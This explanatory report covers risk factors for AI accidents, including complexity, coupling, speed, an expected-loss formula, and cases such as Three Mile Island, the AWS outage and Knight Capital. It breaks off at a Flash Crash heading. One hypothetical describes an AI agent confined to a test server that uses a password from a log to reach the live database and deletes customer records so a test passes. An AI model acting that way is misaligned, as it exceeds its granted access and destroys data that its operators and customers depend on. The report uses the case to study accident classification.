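# Risk factors for AI accidents and how policymakers can identify them early

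## What an AI accident is, and what a risk factor is

An AI accident is substantial, unintended harm that an AI system's behaviour contributed to. An example would be a dispatch program sending a city's ambulances to hospitals that are already full, so that patients die waiting. Using a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account is misuse rather than an accident, because the fraudster intended the harm. A risk factor is a property of a system's design or operation that makes an accident more likely or more severe but is not itself a failure. Examples include a system acting faster than its staff can step in, nobody reviewing its output, and thousands of copies sharing one flaw.

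Researchers took the idea of a risk factor from the study of older technologies such as nuclear plants and aircraft. It interests regulators because inspectors can look for risk factors before anything has gone wrong, instead of waiting to count accidents.

### Accidents, incidents, hazards and near misses

A hypothetical case in *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, shows how AI accidents and risk factors are related. A shipping line installs a computer vision system on its tankers. The system spots obstacles in fog so well that captains sometimes skip the human lookout. One night it fails to warn of half-sunken debris, which tears the hull, and carcinogenic chemicals spill.

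The spill is the accident. The alarm staying silent is a failure, because the system did something other than what its operators wanted. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions turn unfavourable, and the tanker was in such a state as soon as it entered the fog with nobody on watch, whether or not there was debris in the water. If the wreckage had passed a metre from the hull, the crew would have had a near miss, which is an event that could have caused an accident but did not. The risk factor is the fleet's habit of relying on the software alone, which began before any of these events.

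Databases and regulators mostly use a broader term, "incident". In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) apply it whenever the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, even indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The term therefore covers deliberate misuse and copyright infringement by a developer training a model, neither of which is an accident. Perset and Aranda also define a "serious" incident, which includes any death, but they accept that jurisdictions may set different thresholds for seriousness. The word "substantial" in the definition of an accident is similarly open to interpretation.

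Organizations that track AI incidents disagree about whether a near miss counts as one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts "near harm" events as incidents, while the OECD classifies them as hazards, as a comparison of the two definitions in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows. (An OECD hazard can be an event, whereas engineers usually use the word for a state or a source of harm.) The same near miss can therefore raise the incident total in one database but not in the other. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition also determines who has to report what and who may be liable.

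International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) presents this as a precedent for AI. The precedent may be hard to follow, because, as Maas (2018) observed in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, it may be unclear what a near miss would look like in an opaque system. A model that came close to a wrong answer may leave no record of it, whereas two aircraft that pass too close leave a radar trace.

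### Three hard cases

Arnold and Toner also imagine a phone app that screens for skin cancer. Its developer trained and field-tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, and millions of Americans use it to decide whether to see a doctor. A few years later, researchers find thousands of extra late-stage diagnoses among Black patients, and hundreds of deaths. This is an accident because the harm is large, nobody wanted it, and the app's reassurances contributed to it. Yet nothing visibly broke at any particular moment, and the app's overall accuracy could still look good. An app that errs on 0.5% of checks for 95% of its users and on 10.5% of checks for the other 5% has an overall error rate of 1%. A definition that required a malfunction at a particular time would exclude this case, so the OECD had good reason to include a "series of events" in its definition. Even if the developer knew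 the app was less accurate for Black patients and sold it anyway, the deaths would still be an accident in this sense, because foreseeing harm differs from intending it, so calling something an accident does not settle whether anyone is to blame.

Accidents are harder to distinguish from attacks when an adversary is involved. In another of the CSET scenarios, insurgents steal the source code of an air force targeting system, work out which painted patterns it will classify as "enemy", and paint them on school buses. Analysts trust the system's alerts, order strikes, and kill 140 children. This is an attack, even though the analysts did not intend the harm, because it takes only one person who did. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting, makes a similar distinction between the professions of security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety,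 which protects outsiders from the system.

The same weakness can cause an accident or be exploited in an attack. Arnold and Toner pair the buses with a fleet of driverless taxis that brake for Bruce Springsteen's face on a concert advertisement and cause thousands of collisions. Nobody planned the collisions, but the fault is of the same kind, because the vision system met an image its designers had never tested. Intent determines whether an outcome is an accident or an attack, but a fragile vision system is a risk factor for accidents whether or not anyone wants to exploit it. Some outcomes involve both. If an intruder who only wants to copy files inadvertently makes a controller cut the power to a hospital ward, the harm is an accident even though the break-in was deliberate, and security investigators will rightly want to examine the case too.

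The remaining case involves an AI agent, a system that plans and takes a series of actions through software tools, observing the results as it goes. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a failing software test pass and tells it to stay on a test server. The agent finds a password in a log file, uses it to reach the live database, and deletes the customer records that were blocking the test. The deletion was a step in the agent's plan rather than a slip, which raises the question of whether it still counts as an accident.

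Harm caused by an AI agent's own actions is still an accident if no person intended it, because "nobody intended" refers to people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly uses "plans" to mean that an agent's outputs resemble planning, without claiming human-like intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability as malfunctions, separate from malicious use. To an outside victim, however, the agent's actions can look like a burglary. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of an AI system itself causing an incident.

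### Risk factors, causes and failures

Reid and colleagues define a risk factor as a condition of a deployment that raises the likelihood of a failure, and add that an organisation can have one and still deploy successfully. Their definition leaves out severity, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) rightly includes, because some factors increase only the severity of a failure. For example, running ten thousand copies of a program does not make any one copy more likely to err, but it can increase the harm an error causes.

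Risk factors and failures can be hard to separate, even in careful work. Arnold and Toner sort AI failures into robustness (unfamiliar inputs disrupt the system), specification (the system pursues something subtly different from what people wanted) and assurance (people cannot adequately monitor or control it). But a system that nobody can monitor may run for years without failing, so by the definitions above, the lack of monitoring is a risk factor rather than a failure.

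Investigators establish the cause of a particular accident after it happens. They can conclude that the missing lookout caused the tanker's spill, but they cannot tell from one spill how much lookouts help in general. A risk factor may also be present at an accident without contributing to it. To show that something is a risk factor, a researcher has to compare deployments that have it with deployments that lack it, which requires counting the deployments that had no accident. Such counts barely exist for AI, so most claims about risk factors rely on reasoning about how a factor could cause accidents and on analogies with older technologies.

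The analogy goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, that some systems are so complex and tightly coupled that accidents are normal in them. Maas applied the argument to AI in 2018. He thought many AI systems would be more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because they are opaque and fast and their operators have aims besides safety, and he expected competition to make these problems worse. He made exceptions for cases where a slow human organisation acts on the output, such as criminal sentencing, because staff have time to catch errors. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on system safety, a related engineering field that has dealt for decades with accidents in software-controlled machinery.

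Arnold and Toner turned this kind of reasoning into a short list for policymakers in July 2021. They expected severe AI accidents to be more likely under five conditions:

- **Competitive pressure.** Organisations that fear falling behind deploy buggy systems and cut corners on testing and operator training.
- **System complexity.** Many components depend on one another in opaque ways, so an error spreads unpredictably and staff struggle to detect or trace it.
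- **Speed.** The system does damage before its operators realise that there is a problem.
- **Untrained or distracted users.** People trust the system too much, or their attention drifts after long stretches of routine use.
- **Many instances.** One model runs in many places at once, so one error does harm in all of them.

Arnold and Toner called the accident scenarios in the brief, including the tanker, the cancer app and the buses, "fictional, but plausible" and modelled most of them on real events. The Springsteen taxis follow a 2018 news story about a Chinese system that was fooled by a face in a bus advertisement. For their list of risk factors, they drew on AI accidents that had already happened, such as wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, and on older disasters. Their example of competitive pressure, the Boeing 737 MAX, does not use machine learning. They did not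 estimate how much any factor raises the risk.

### Expected loss in three terms

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a way to keep such factors apart. They write the expected loss from one decision as a product:

**E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. Srivastava and Sah score A from 0 to 1 on three questions: whether a person or the system decides, how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly people detect a failure. They take the highest of the three scores, reasoning that one open path is enough for harm to occur.

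The derivation is short. If a decision that does no harm costs nothing, expected loss is P(H) × E[S | H]. Harm can follow a failure or arise without one, so

P(H) = P(H | F, A) × P(F | A) + P(H | no F, A) × P(no F | A).

Srivastava and Sah then assume that harm requires a failure, which removes everything after the plus sign. They also assume that the level of automation does not change the failure rate, which reduces P(F | A) to P(F).

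A hypothetical system makes a million decisions a day and fails once in every 10,000, or 100 times a day. Automatic checks and human reviewers stop 90% of the failures, which leaves 10 harms a day. Each harm costs $5,000 on average, so the expected loss is $50,000 a day. The table changes this system in five ways to show where each risk factor enters the calculation. All the numbers, including the sizes of the changes, are invented.

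| Factor | Term it mainly raises | Invented change | Expected loss per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting point) | – | – | $50,000 |
| Competitive pressure | P(F) | Less testing doubles failures to 200 | $100,000 |
| System complexity | P(H \| F, A) and E[S \| H] | 20% of failures do harm, at $10,000 each | $200,000 |
| Speed | P(H \| F, A) | 80% of failures do harm before anyone reacts | $400,000 |
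| Untrained or distracted users | P(H \| F, A) | 30% of failures do harm | $150,000 |
| Many instances | E[S \| H], counted per event | Failures arrive together | $50,000 or more |

Because the terms multiply, the effects of the risk factors multiply too. Competitive pressure and speed together raise the loss to $800,000 a day, sixteen times the starting point.

Running many instances of one model has an odd effect in the table, and the reason matters for regulation. Suppose all million daily decisions run on one model with a hidden flaw that shows on one day in 10,000, about once in 27 years, and makes every decision that day fail. The average is still 100 failures a day and the expected loss is still $50,000 a day, the same as if the failures were spread evenly, but the whole $500 million loss falls on one day. The expected loss rises only if harms do more damage when they happen together,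 as they do when a hospital has to treat a thousand casualties on the same night.

The formula also shows why near misses are worth recording. An inspector who sees 10 harms a day cannot tell whether the system fails 10 times with no protection or 100 times with good protection. If the operator dismissed the reviewers, harms would stay at 10 a day in the first case but rise to 100 in the second. The inspector can tell the two cases apart only with a log of the failures that people caught, and Srivastava and Sah list such logs among the data their method needs.

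None of this is evidence that automation causes harm. In Srivastava and Sah's main worked example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month, 3% of decisions fail, and each harm costs $50,000. Human review cuts the expected monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000, but only because they assume that reviewers catch 85% of failures, compared with 15% in the automated version. Their one real case, the 2012 trading loss at Knight Capital, illustrates the formula but does not test it.

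They also conclude that highly automated systems usually gain more from better oversight than from better models. Multiplication alone does not support this, since halving any one term halves the loss. The conclusion also assumes that firms have already made the cheap improvements in accuracy but not those in oversight. That may well be true of many firms, but it needs to be checked in each one.

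### Where the two assumptions break down

An AI system can harm people while doing exactly what its designers specified. In one CSET scenario, navigation apps steer drivers around a blocked motorway during a wildfire and onto side roads that are empty because the authorities have evacuated the area. The traffic data are correct and the route is the fastest, but the fire traps the cars. The assumption that harm requires a failure suits tasks with a checkable right answer, such as reading a postcode, but not cases like this one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes more generally between risks from what a model fails to do and risks from what it does competently. He also notes, following Perrow, that a complex and tightly coupled system may go wrong even when all its parts appear to work as intended.

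The assumption holds if "failure" means any departure from what people really wanted, as it does when Arnold and Toner class the wildfire case as a failure of specification. But testers can then no longer measure P(F) before release, because they check a system against its specification, and here the specification itself is wrong. Analysts can instead keep "failure" narrow and restore the missing term. In the million-decision system, if one correct decision in 100,000 does harm, that adds about 10 harms a day, as many as all the failures cause under good review. Reviewers would probably approve most of these harmful decisions, since each output looks right.

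The formula assumes that automation doesn't change the failure rate, P(F). This doesn't matter for a single deployment that stays as it is, because P(F) can be read as the failure rate at that level of automation. But the assumption can make the formula inaccurate when someone uses it to predict what will happen if a firm removes its reviewers. Srivastava and Sah think the assumption is plausible where one team builds and validates the model and a separate team decides how to deploy it, and they describe how it can fail in either direction. A firm may test a system harder because no one will be watching it, which lowers P(F). Or the automated system may take on far more decisions, including unusual ones that expose new faults, which raises P(F). If full automation lets 80% of failures through, the formula predicts a loss of $400,000 a day. If the failure rate also doubles, the actual loss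 is $800,000 a day.

The assumption is weakest for agents, because they work in long chains of steps. Reid and colleagues note that in long-horizon planning, early errors compound over every later step. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and a task takes 20 steps. If no one checks its work, about 18% of tasks will include a mistake. If a person checks every step and catches nine in ten mistakes, about 2% will. The model is the same in both cases, but the level of automation changes the failure rate per task about ninefold.

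Counting failures by the step rather than by the task puts the person's checking back in P(H | F, A), where it belongs in the formula. The difficulty is then severity, because a mistake at step 3 that nobody notices until step 20 has had seventeen steps to do damage. Srivastava and Sah accept that for agents the severity term may grow along with the chance of harm, although their formula holds severity constant as automation rises. They list the link between severity and automation among their open questions, and propose testing the link between automation and failure by comparing pre-release error rates across systems with different levels of automation.

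## Complexity and tight coupling

When an AI agent makes a mistake early in a task, the damage depends on whether anyone can see which later steps rely on it and whether there is time to stop them. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents treats these as two separate properties of a system. A system has interactive complexity if its parts affect one another in ways that its operators cannot foresee or easily see. It is tightly coupled if what happens in one part immediately affects another, with no buffer between them. A normal accident occurs when small failures interact in a system with both properties. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the way the system works, even if they happen rarely.

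### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, lists the signs of each property. In a complex system, parts stand close together, one component serves several others, outputs feed back into earlier stages, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and staff can fall back only on the spare parts and buffers that designers provided in advance. Perrow calls a system linear if it lacks the signs of complexity. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of system:

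| | Linear | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tightly coupled** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what went wrong but cannot stop the failure from spreading. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and staff can stop the line while they fix it. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a nuclear plant, failures can interact in ways that baffle the staff, who have little time to work them out. A system's complexity and coupling can also change. Perrow notes that air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft apart.

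Complexity and coupling are easier to illustrate than to measure. Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* quotes the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins, who complained in 1999 about "ill-defined concepts" and the lack of criteria for measuring the two dimensions. Vague definitions allow people to classify the same accident differently. Maas lists the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among the accidents that analysts have explained with Perrow's theory, but Perrow says it was not a normal accident, because designers and managers made large, avoidable mistakes. Before anything had gone wrong, two inspectors could likewise disagree about whether a hospital's AI system was prone to normal accidents.

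### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve opens if the pressure climbs too high. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), describes the failures in detail:

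1. A faulty valve let water into the equipment that purifies the steam generators' water supply, and the supply stopped. Staff had noticed the fault before, but their repair had not worked.
2. Backup water could not reach the steam generators, because workers had left two valves closed after a routine test. Steam generators of this design can boil dry in two or three minutes, so heat built up in the reactor.
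3. The pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open. Cooling water began to escape.
4. An indicator in the control room showed that the relief valve was closed. It registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Readings from the valve's drain pipe might have revealed the truth, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and those readings were no longer reliable.
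5. Emergency pumps injected more water. The operators saw the pressurizer filling up and cut back the flow, because their training had taught them that a completely full pressurizer could damage the plant. They had no gauge for the water level in the core.

More than half of the core melted, and Perrow writes that all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. He counts four failures, which appear to be the water in the purifying equipment, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, the failures made a correct reading misleading. The pressurizer was filling while the core was losing water, and the operators took the rising level as a sign that there was too much water.

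A presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators. Consultants to the nuclear regulator concluded instead that the human errors came from poor equipment design, information, procedures and training.

### The argument that accidents are inevitable

Perrow starts from the premise that any part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson stresses that accidents can also happen without any component failing, as when the navigation apps sent drivers into the wildfire. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies her point to AI. In one example, a model for allocating healthcare used each patient's past costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs even though no part of it had broken. Leveson's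 hazard analysis method, STPA, therefore covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Her point extends Perrow's pessimism, because making every component more reliable would not prevent accidents of this kind.

Perrow's next premise is that small failures in a complex system can combine in ways that nobody has prepared for. A plant with 1,000 valves has 499,500 possible pairs of faulty valves and about 166 million possible sets of three. No training programme can cover them all, and the nuclear industry's training did not simulate accidents with multiple failures.

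Kroll and colleagues object that many famous disasters came from hazards that people knew about but did not act on, for social, political and economic reasons, rather than from freak interactions. Three Mile Island gives this objection some support. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the emergency water in a very similar accident. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had asked the company to warn other plants, but it did so only after Three Mile Island. Perrow replies that such a warning stands out only in hindsight, since the regulator received about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. The right response was also uncertain. After the accident, operators at another plant followed the new instructions and found them dangerous, and experts revised them back towards the old ones. The objection is stronger for the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which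 killed thousands of people and which Perrow classes as avoidable.

If failures combine unpredictably and tight coupling spreads them before anyone understands them, even the best-run plant will eventually have an accident. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a reply by Shrivastava and colleagues, who argue that this inevitability does not matter in practice if the expected wait for an accident is far longer than the system's working life.

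One operator might reasonably accept a risk of normal accidents that a national regulator, who oversees many systems, could not ignore. Suppose each system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a normal accident each year. Over 40 years, the chance of an accident in a given system is 0.4%. If a country has 1,000 such systems and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident over the same period is about 98%.

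Perrow also doubts that better organisation can solve the problem. Complex systems need decentralised control, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected interaction. But tightly coupled systems need centralised control, because the response must be quick and coordinated, and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. It is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to have both.

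Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators responded by studying high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with few accidents (Dietterich, 2018, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*). According to the organisational theorist Karl Weick, these organisations put safety first, train continuously, keep backups, and let people on the spot make decisions. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that this could resolve Perrow's dilemma, because an organisation can safely leave decisions to the people closest to the problem if everyone shares the same goals and safety culture. Dietterich concludes that people and AI in high-risk applications must function together as a high-reliability organisation.

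Studying only successful organisations cannot show that their habits caused the success, because other organisations may have had the same habits and still had accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the record of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. Perrow, who is not neutral because he proposed the rival theory, writes that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and organisations failed to learn from accidents when the lessons conflicted with group interests.

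Shrivastava and colleagues reconcile the theories by arguing that they describe different periods in an organisation's life. At first, staff follow the procedures and the organisation is highly reliable. After years without an accident, they start to take shortcuts, which the researcher Scott Snook called "practical drift". The shortcuts may do little harm while teams can work separately, but an emergency can force them to coordinate closely when they are no longer ready to. In the case Snook studied, two US fighter jets shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials, in clear weather, although the helicopters were following an announced flight plan. If this account is right, a safety assessment of an AI deployment can go out of date even if nobody changes the software.

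### Tests of the theory

Researchers have rarely tested Perrow's theory against data, as *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) observes. The main tests come from Frederick Wolf's work on oil refineries. Wolf modelled a refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and connection points, and used this model to estimate the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Sammarco reports that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

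Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, suggests that managers can create tight coupling through budget decisions, as well as through their choice of manufacturing process. Across 70 US refineries between 1993 and 1997, he found a statistically significant link (p = .01) between the resources available to a refinery and its record of accidental releases. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a study of the same sample, also found this link after controlling for complexity and coupling, but found no significant link between releases and capital spending on health, safety and the environment.

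These results fit Perrow's theory but do not prove it. A complex refinery may have more pipes that can leak, which would produce more releases even if failures never interacted. A count of releases can also include ordinary component failures, which Perrow says are far more common than normal accidents.

Sammarco tested another of the theory's claims, that complexity makes a system harder to understand. He asked 32 people to use simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, but only five of his 15 measures of complexity correlated with their judgements. The experiment links complexity to confusion but does not show that complexity leads to accidents, and it does not give inspectors a general way to score a system.

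### Applying the theory to AI

Maas argues that AI systems count as complex because they are opaque. Developers cannot formally prove how a neural network will behave or simulate every real-world situation. After an error, it may be unclear whether the cause was a faulty sensor, biased training data or a malicious input. He adds that many AI systems are tightly coupled, especially those that work within large networks or compete with other fast systems.

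Opacity is not quite the same as interactive complexity. Perrow was mainly concerned with how parts affect one another, but an image classifier can be opaque even if it works alone. Kroll and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that a large model may look like a single component but combines a vast number of components, inputs and human choices. Even so, an opaque model that only sends suggestions to one clerk is loosely coupled, so it is more like Perrow's university than his nuclear plant.

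Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy argue in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023) that as AI spreads, algorithms will interact directly with one another and form tightly coupled systems whose capacity for harm nobody can predict. They conclude that a normal accident will eventually happen.

But systems can be connected without being tightly coupled. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would cause failures across the world. Perrow writes that widespread repairs prevented many of these failures, and that those that occurred, in cash machines, power plants and traffic lights, stayed isolated. He concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. Whether the prediction by Bianchi and colleagues holds therefore depends on how much slack remains between AI systems, including agents that act on one another's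 output.

Maas makes an exception for slow human organisations, such as courts that use a sentencing algorithm, because they also have slack. Officials can in principle test the algorithm's output for statistical discrepancies, and keeping a human in the loop to approve each action adds little delay because the process already waits for people. Maas adds that this holds only "for now", since organisations can speed up. Someone also has to use the available time to run such tests, because a judge who sees one case at a time may miss a bias that is visible only across thousands.

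### Safeguards that cause accidents

Every safety device adds another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. At Three Mile Island, engineers had installed the misleading indicator because the relief valve had failed earlier. Sagan argued that redundancy can do more harm than good. Maas extends the argument to AI, where self-monitoring software and automatic shutdowns may fail quietly or encourage users to take more risks. Williams and Yampolskiy make a similar point about tools that explain an AI system's errors, since a system that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading explanation.

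High-reliability researchers, by contrast, count redundancy among the habits that keep organisations safe. Either side can be right, depending on how often a safeguard causes accidents itself. Suppose a dangerous situation arises ten times a year and a safeguard misses one in a hundred of them, causing one accident every ten years. A second, independent safeguard with the same miss rate would cut this to one every thousand years. But if the new safeguard also misfires once every ten years, and each misfire causes an accident, the rate returns to about one a decade. An inspector therefore needs a record of a safeguard's misfires as well as its successes.

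### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, redundant software set off a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other organisations. The outage involved no learned model, only programs following rules that programmers had written, so it is evidence about coupling in automated infrastructure, not about the opacity of AI.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the problem to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. One program produces updated plans for where to send traffic. Three copies of another program, called the Enactor, apply those plans independently from separate locations, for resilience. Late on 19 October, they interfered with one another:

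1. One Enactor was running unusually slowly and was still applying an old plan. It had checked that its plan was newer than the previous one, but it made this check only once, at the start.
2. A faster Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting obsolete ones. At the same time, the slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
3. The faster Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address for the regional service and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

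The bug is of a kind programmers know well, in which a program checks a condition and then acts after the condition has changed. Better testing might have caught it, in line with the objection by Kroll and colleagues.

The rest of the outage fits Perrow's theory more closely. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued for nearly 12 more hours. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had to check each one regularly, and those checks depended on the database. When the database came back, the software had to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts timed out and the work piled up. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work, restarted machines selectively, and restored contact with all the servers by 5:28 a.m.

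The backlog then delayed network settings for newly launched servers. Some healthy equipment failed automatic health checks, and another safeguard responded by taking working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched that safeguard off, which brought the healthy capacity back. Slack in the system limited the damage elsewhere. Rented virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies.

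AWS disabled the address software worldwide and said it would fix the bug before turning it back on. It also said it would limit how much capacity failed health checks could remove, and slow incoming work when queues grew long. These limits loosen the coupling, so they could also contain failures from bugs nobody has found yet. Maas similarly recommends reducing the coupling or opacity of AI systems where possible, and restricting their speed or autonomy outside the conditions they were built for. He thinks this may be easier with AI than with a nuclear plant, because developers can configure AI in more ways. Regulators can check how tightly a system is coupled without understanding how the model works, by asking operators which other services stop when the system stops, and how long staff have to respond before those services stop.

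## Speed beyond human reaction

The time that staff have to respond matters in loosely coupled systems too. An AI system is too fast for its operators if harm builds up more quickly than they can detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the system. This depends on the operators and the type of harm as well as the system's processing speed. A spam filter that checks a million emails a second may leave its operators plenty of time, because a misfiled email does little harm. A program that approves one loan an hour, day and night, can be too fast for a bank that audits its loans once a quarter, because it approves about 2,000 loans between audits.

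Speed and tight coupling often occur together, but a system can have either one alone. Suppose a hospital's software emails test results to patients, and a fault sends 1,000 emails a minute to the wrong addresses. Each email breaches one patient's privacy and has no effect on the next, so the system is loosely coupled, but it exposes 10,000 patients in ten minutes. Now suppose an AI system at a waterworks adds too little of the chemical that stops lead dissolving from old pipes. The system is tightly coupled because the town has no stored water or other supply, so every change in treatment goes straight to the taps. But the lead does its damage over weeks, and a weekly water test could reveal the fault in time to prevent most of it. A reserve supply would help the town, while the hospital has to send its emails more slowly or stop them sooner.

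### Harm before the stop

A simple formula estimates how much harm a fast system does before its operators stop it:

**Harm before the stop = harmful actions per minute × harm per action × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to halt)**

If a bank's software makes 100 wrong payments a minute, each costing $50, and staff take 40 minutes to stop it, the bank loses $200,000. Halving the number of wrong payments per minute, the cost of each one, or the time staff take to stop the software would halve the loss.

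A delay between an action and its effect also helps if staff can cancel the action in the meantime. If the bank holds every payment for 30 minutes, staff who stop the software after 40 minutes can still cancel the last 30 minutes' payments. Only the first ten minutes' payments go through, and the loss falls to $50,000. A 40-minute hold would prevent the loss. Williams and Yampolskiy list this delay among four conditions for timely intervention. The others are how visible the problem is, how attentive operators are, and whether they can correct the problem.

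The formula assumes that harmful actions continue at a steady rate and that each does a similar amount of harm. It is little use when a single action does all the damage, as when an agent deletes a database, because stopping the agent afterward would not reduce the harm.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software led to a loss of more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the sequence of events in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

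The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, customers' orders activated Power Peg on that server. Without the counter to stop it, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers had all the shares they wanted, and 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades.

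That is about 89,000 trades a minute, at an average loss of $115 each, or roughly $10 million a minute. The formula necessarily reproduces the total here, because the loss per trade is that total divided by the number of trades, but it is useful for estimating what an earlier stop would have saved. At the same average rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The true figure might have been lower, because the fault spread to more servers during the morning. It would also have depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the unwanted shares.

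Knight had chances to stop sooner. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but the account held shares from several sources and they could not quickly tell where these came from. The program kept trading while they looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

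The SEC's account suggests that staff spent much of the 45 minutes deciding what to do, since they saw the symptom early and Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC did not give separate times for detecting, deciding and halting.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without anyone first diagnosing the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales. If these positions had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

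The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Estimating the chance of failure from one loss

Srivastava and Sah apply their three-part formula for expected loss to Knight. They put the loss at $440 million, although the SEC order they cite gives a different figure. They assume a 0.9 chance that a failure does harm and a maximum loss of $500 million. Solving $440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million gives a failure probability, P(F), of about 0.98 for each software release.

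The paper then compares two reforms. Better oversight, including a five-minute halt, cuts the chance that a failure does harm to 0.15 and the expected loss by 83%, to $74 million. Better testing cuts the failure probability to 0.1 and the expected loss by 90%, to $45 million.

The calculation treats one actual loss as an average. Expected loss is the average over all releases, including the many that go smoothly, whereas Knight lost $440 million on a release that failed. The size of that loss doesn't show how often releases fail. If 98% of Knight's releases had failed like this, the firm would have gone out of business before the accident. If only one release in 1,000 failed this way, the expected loss would be $450,000 per release, but the loss from a single failure could still be $440 million.

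This objection invalidates the 90% reduction, which starts from the failure probability of 0.98, but not the 83% reduction, which depends only on the fall from 0.9 to 0.15, both of which are assumptions. To estimate the 0.98 failure probability, an analyst would need to know how many releases Knight made and how many of them failed.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

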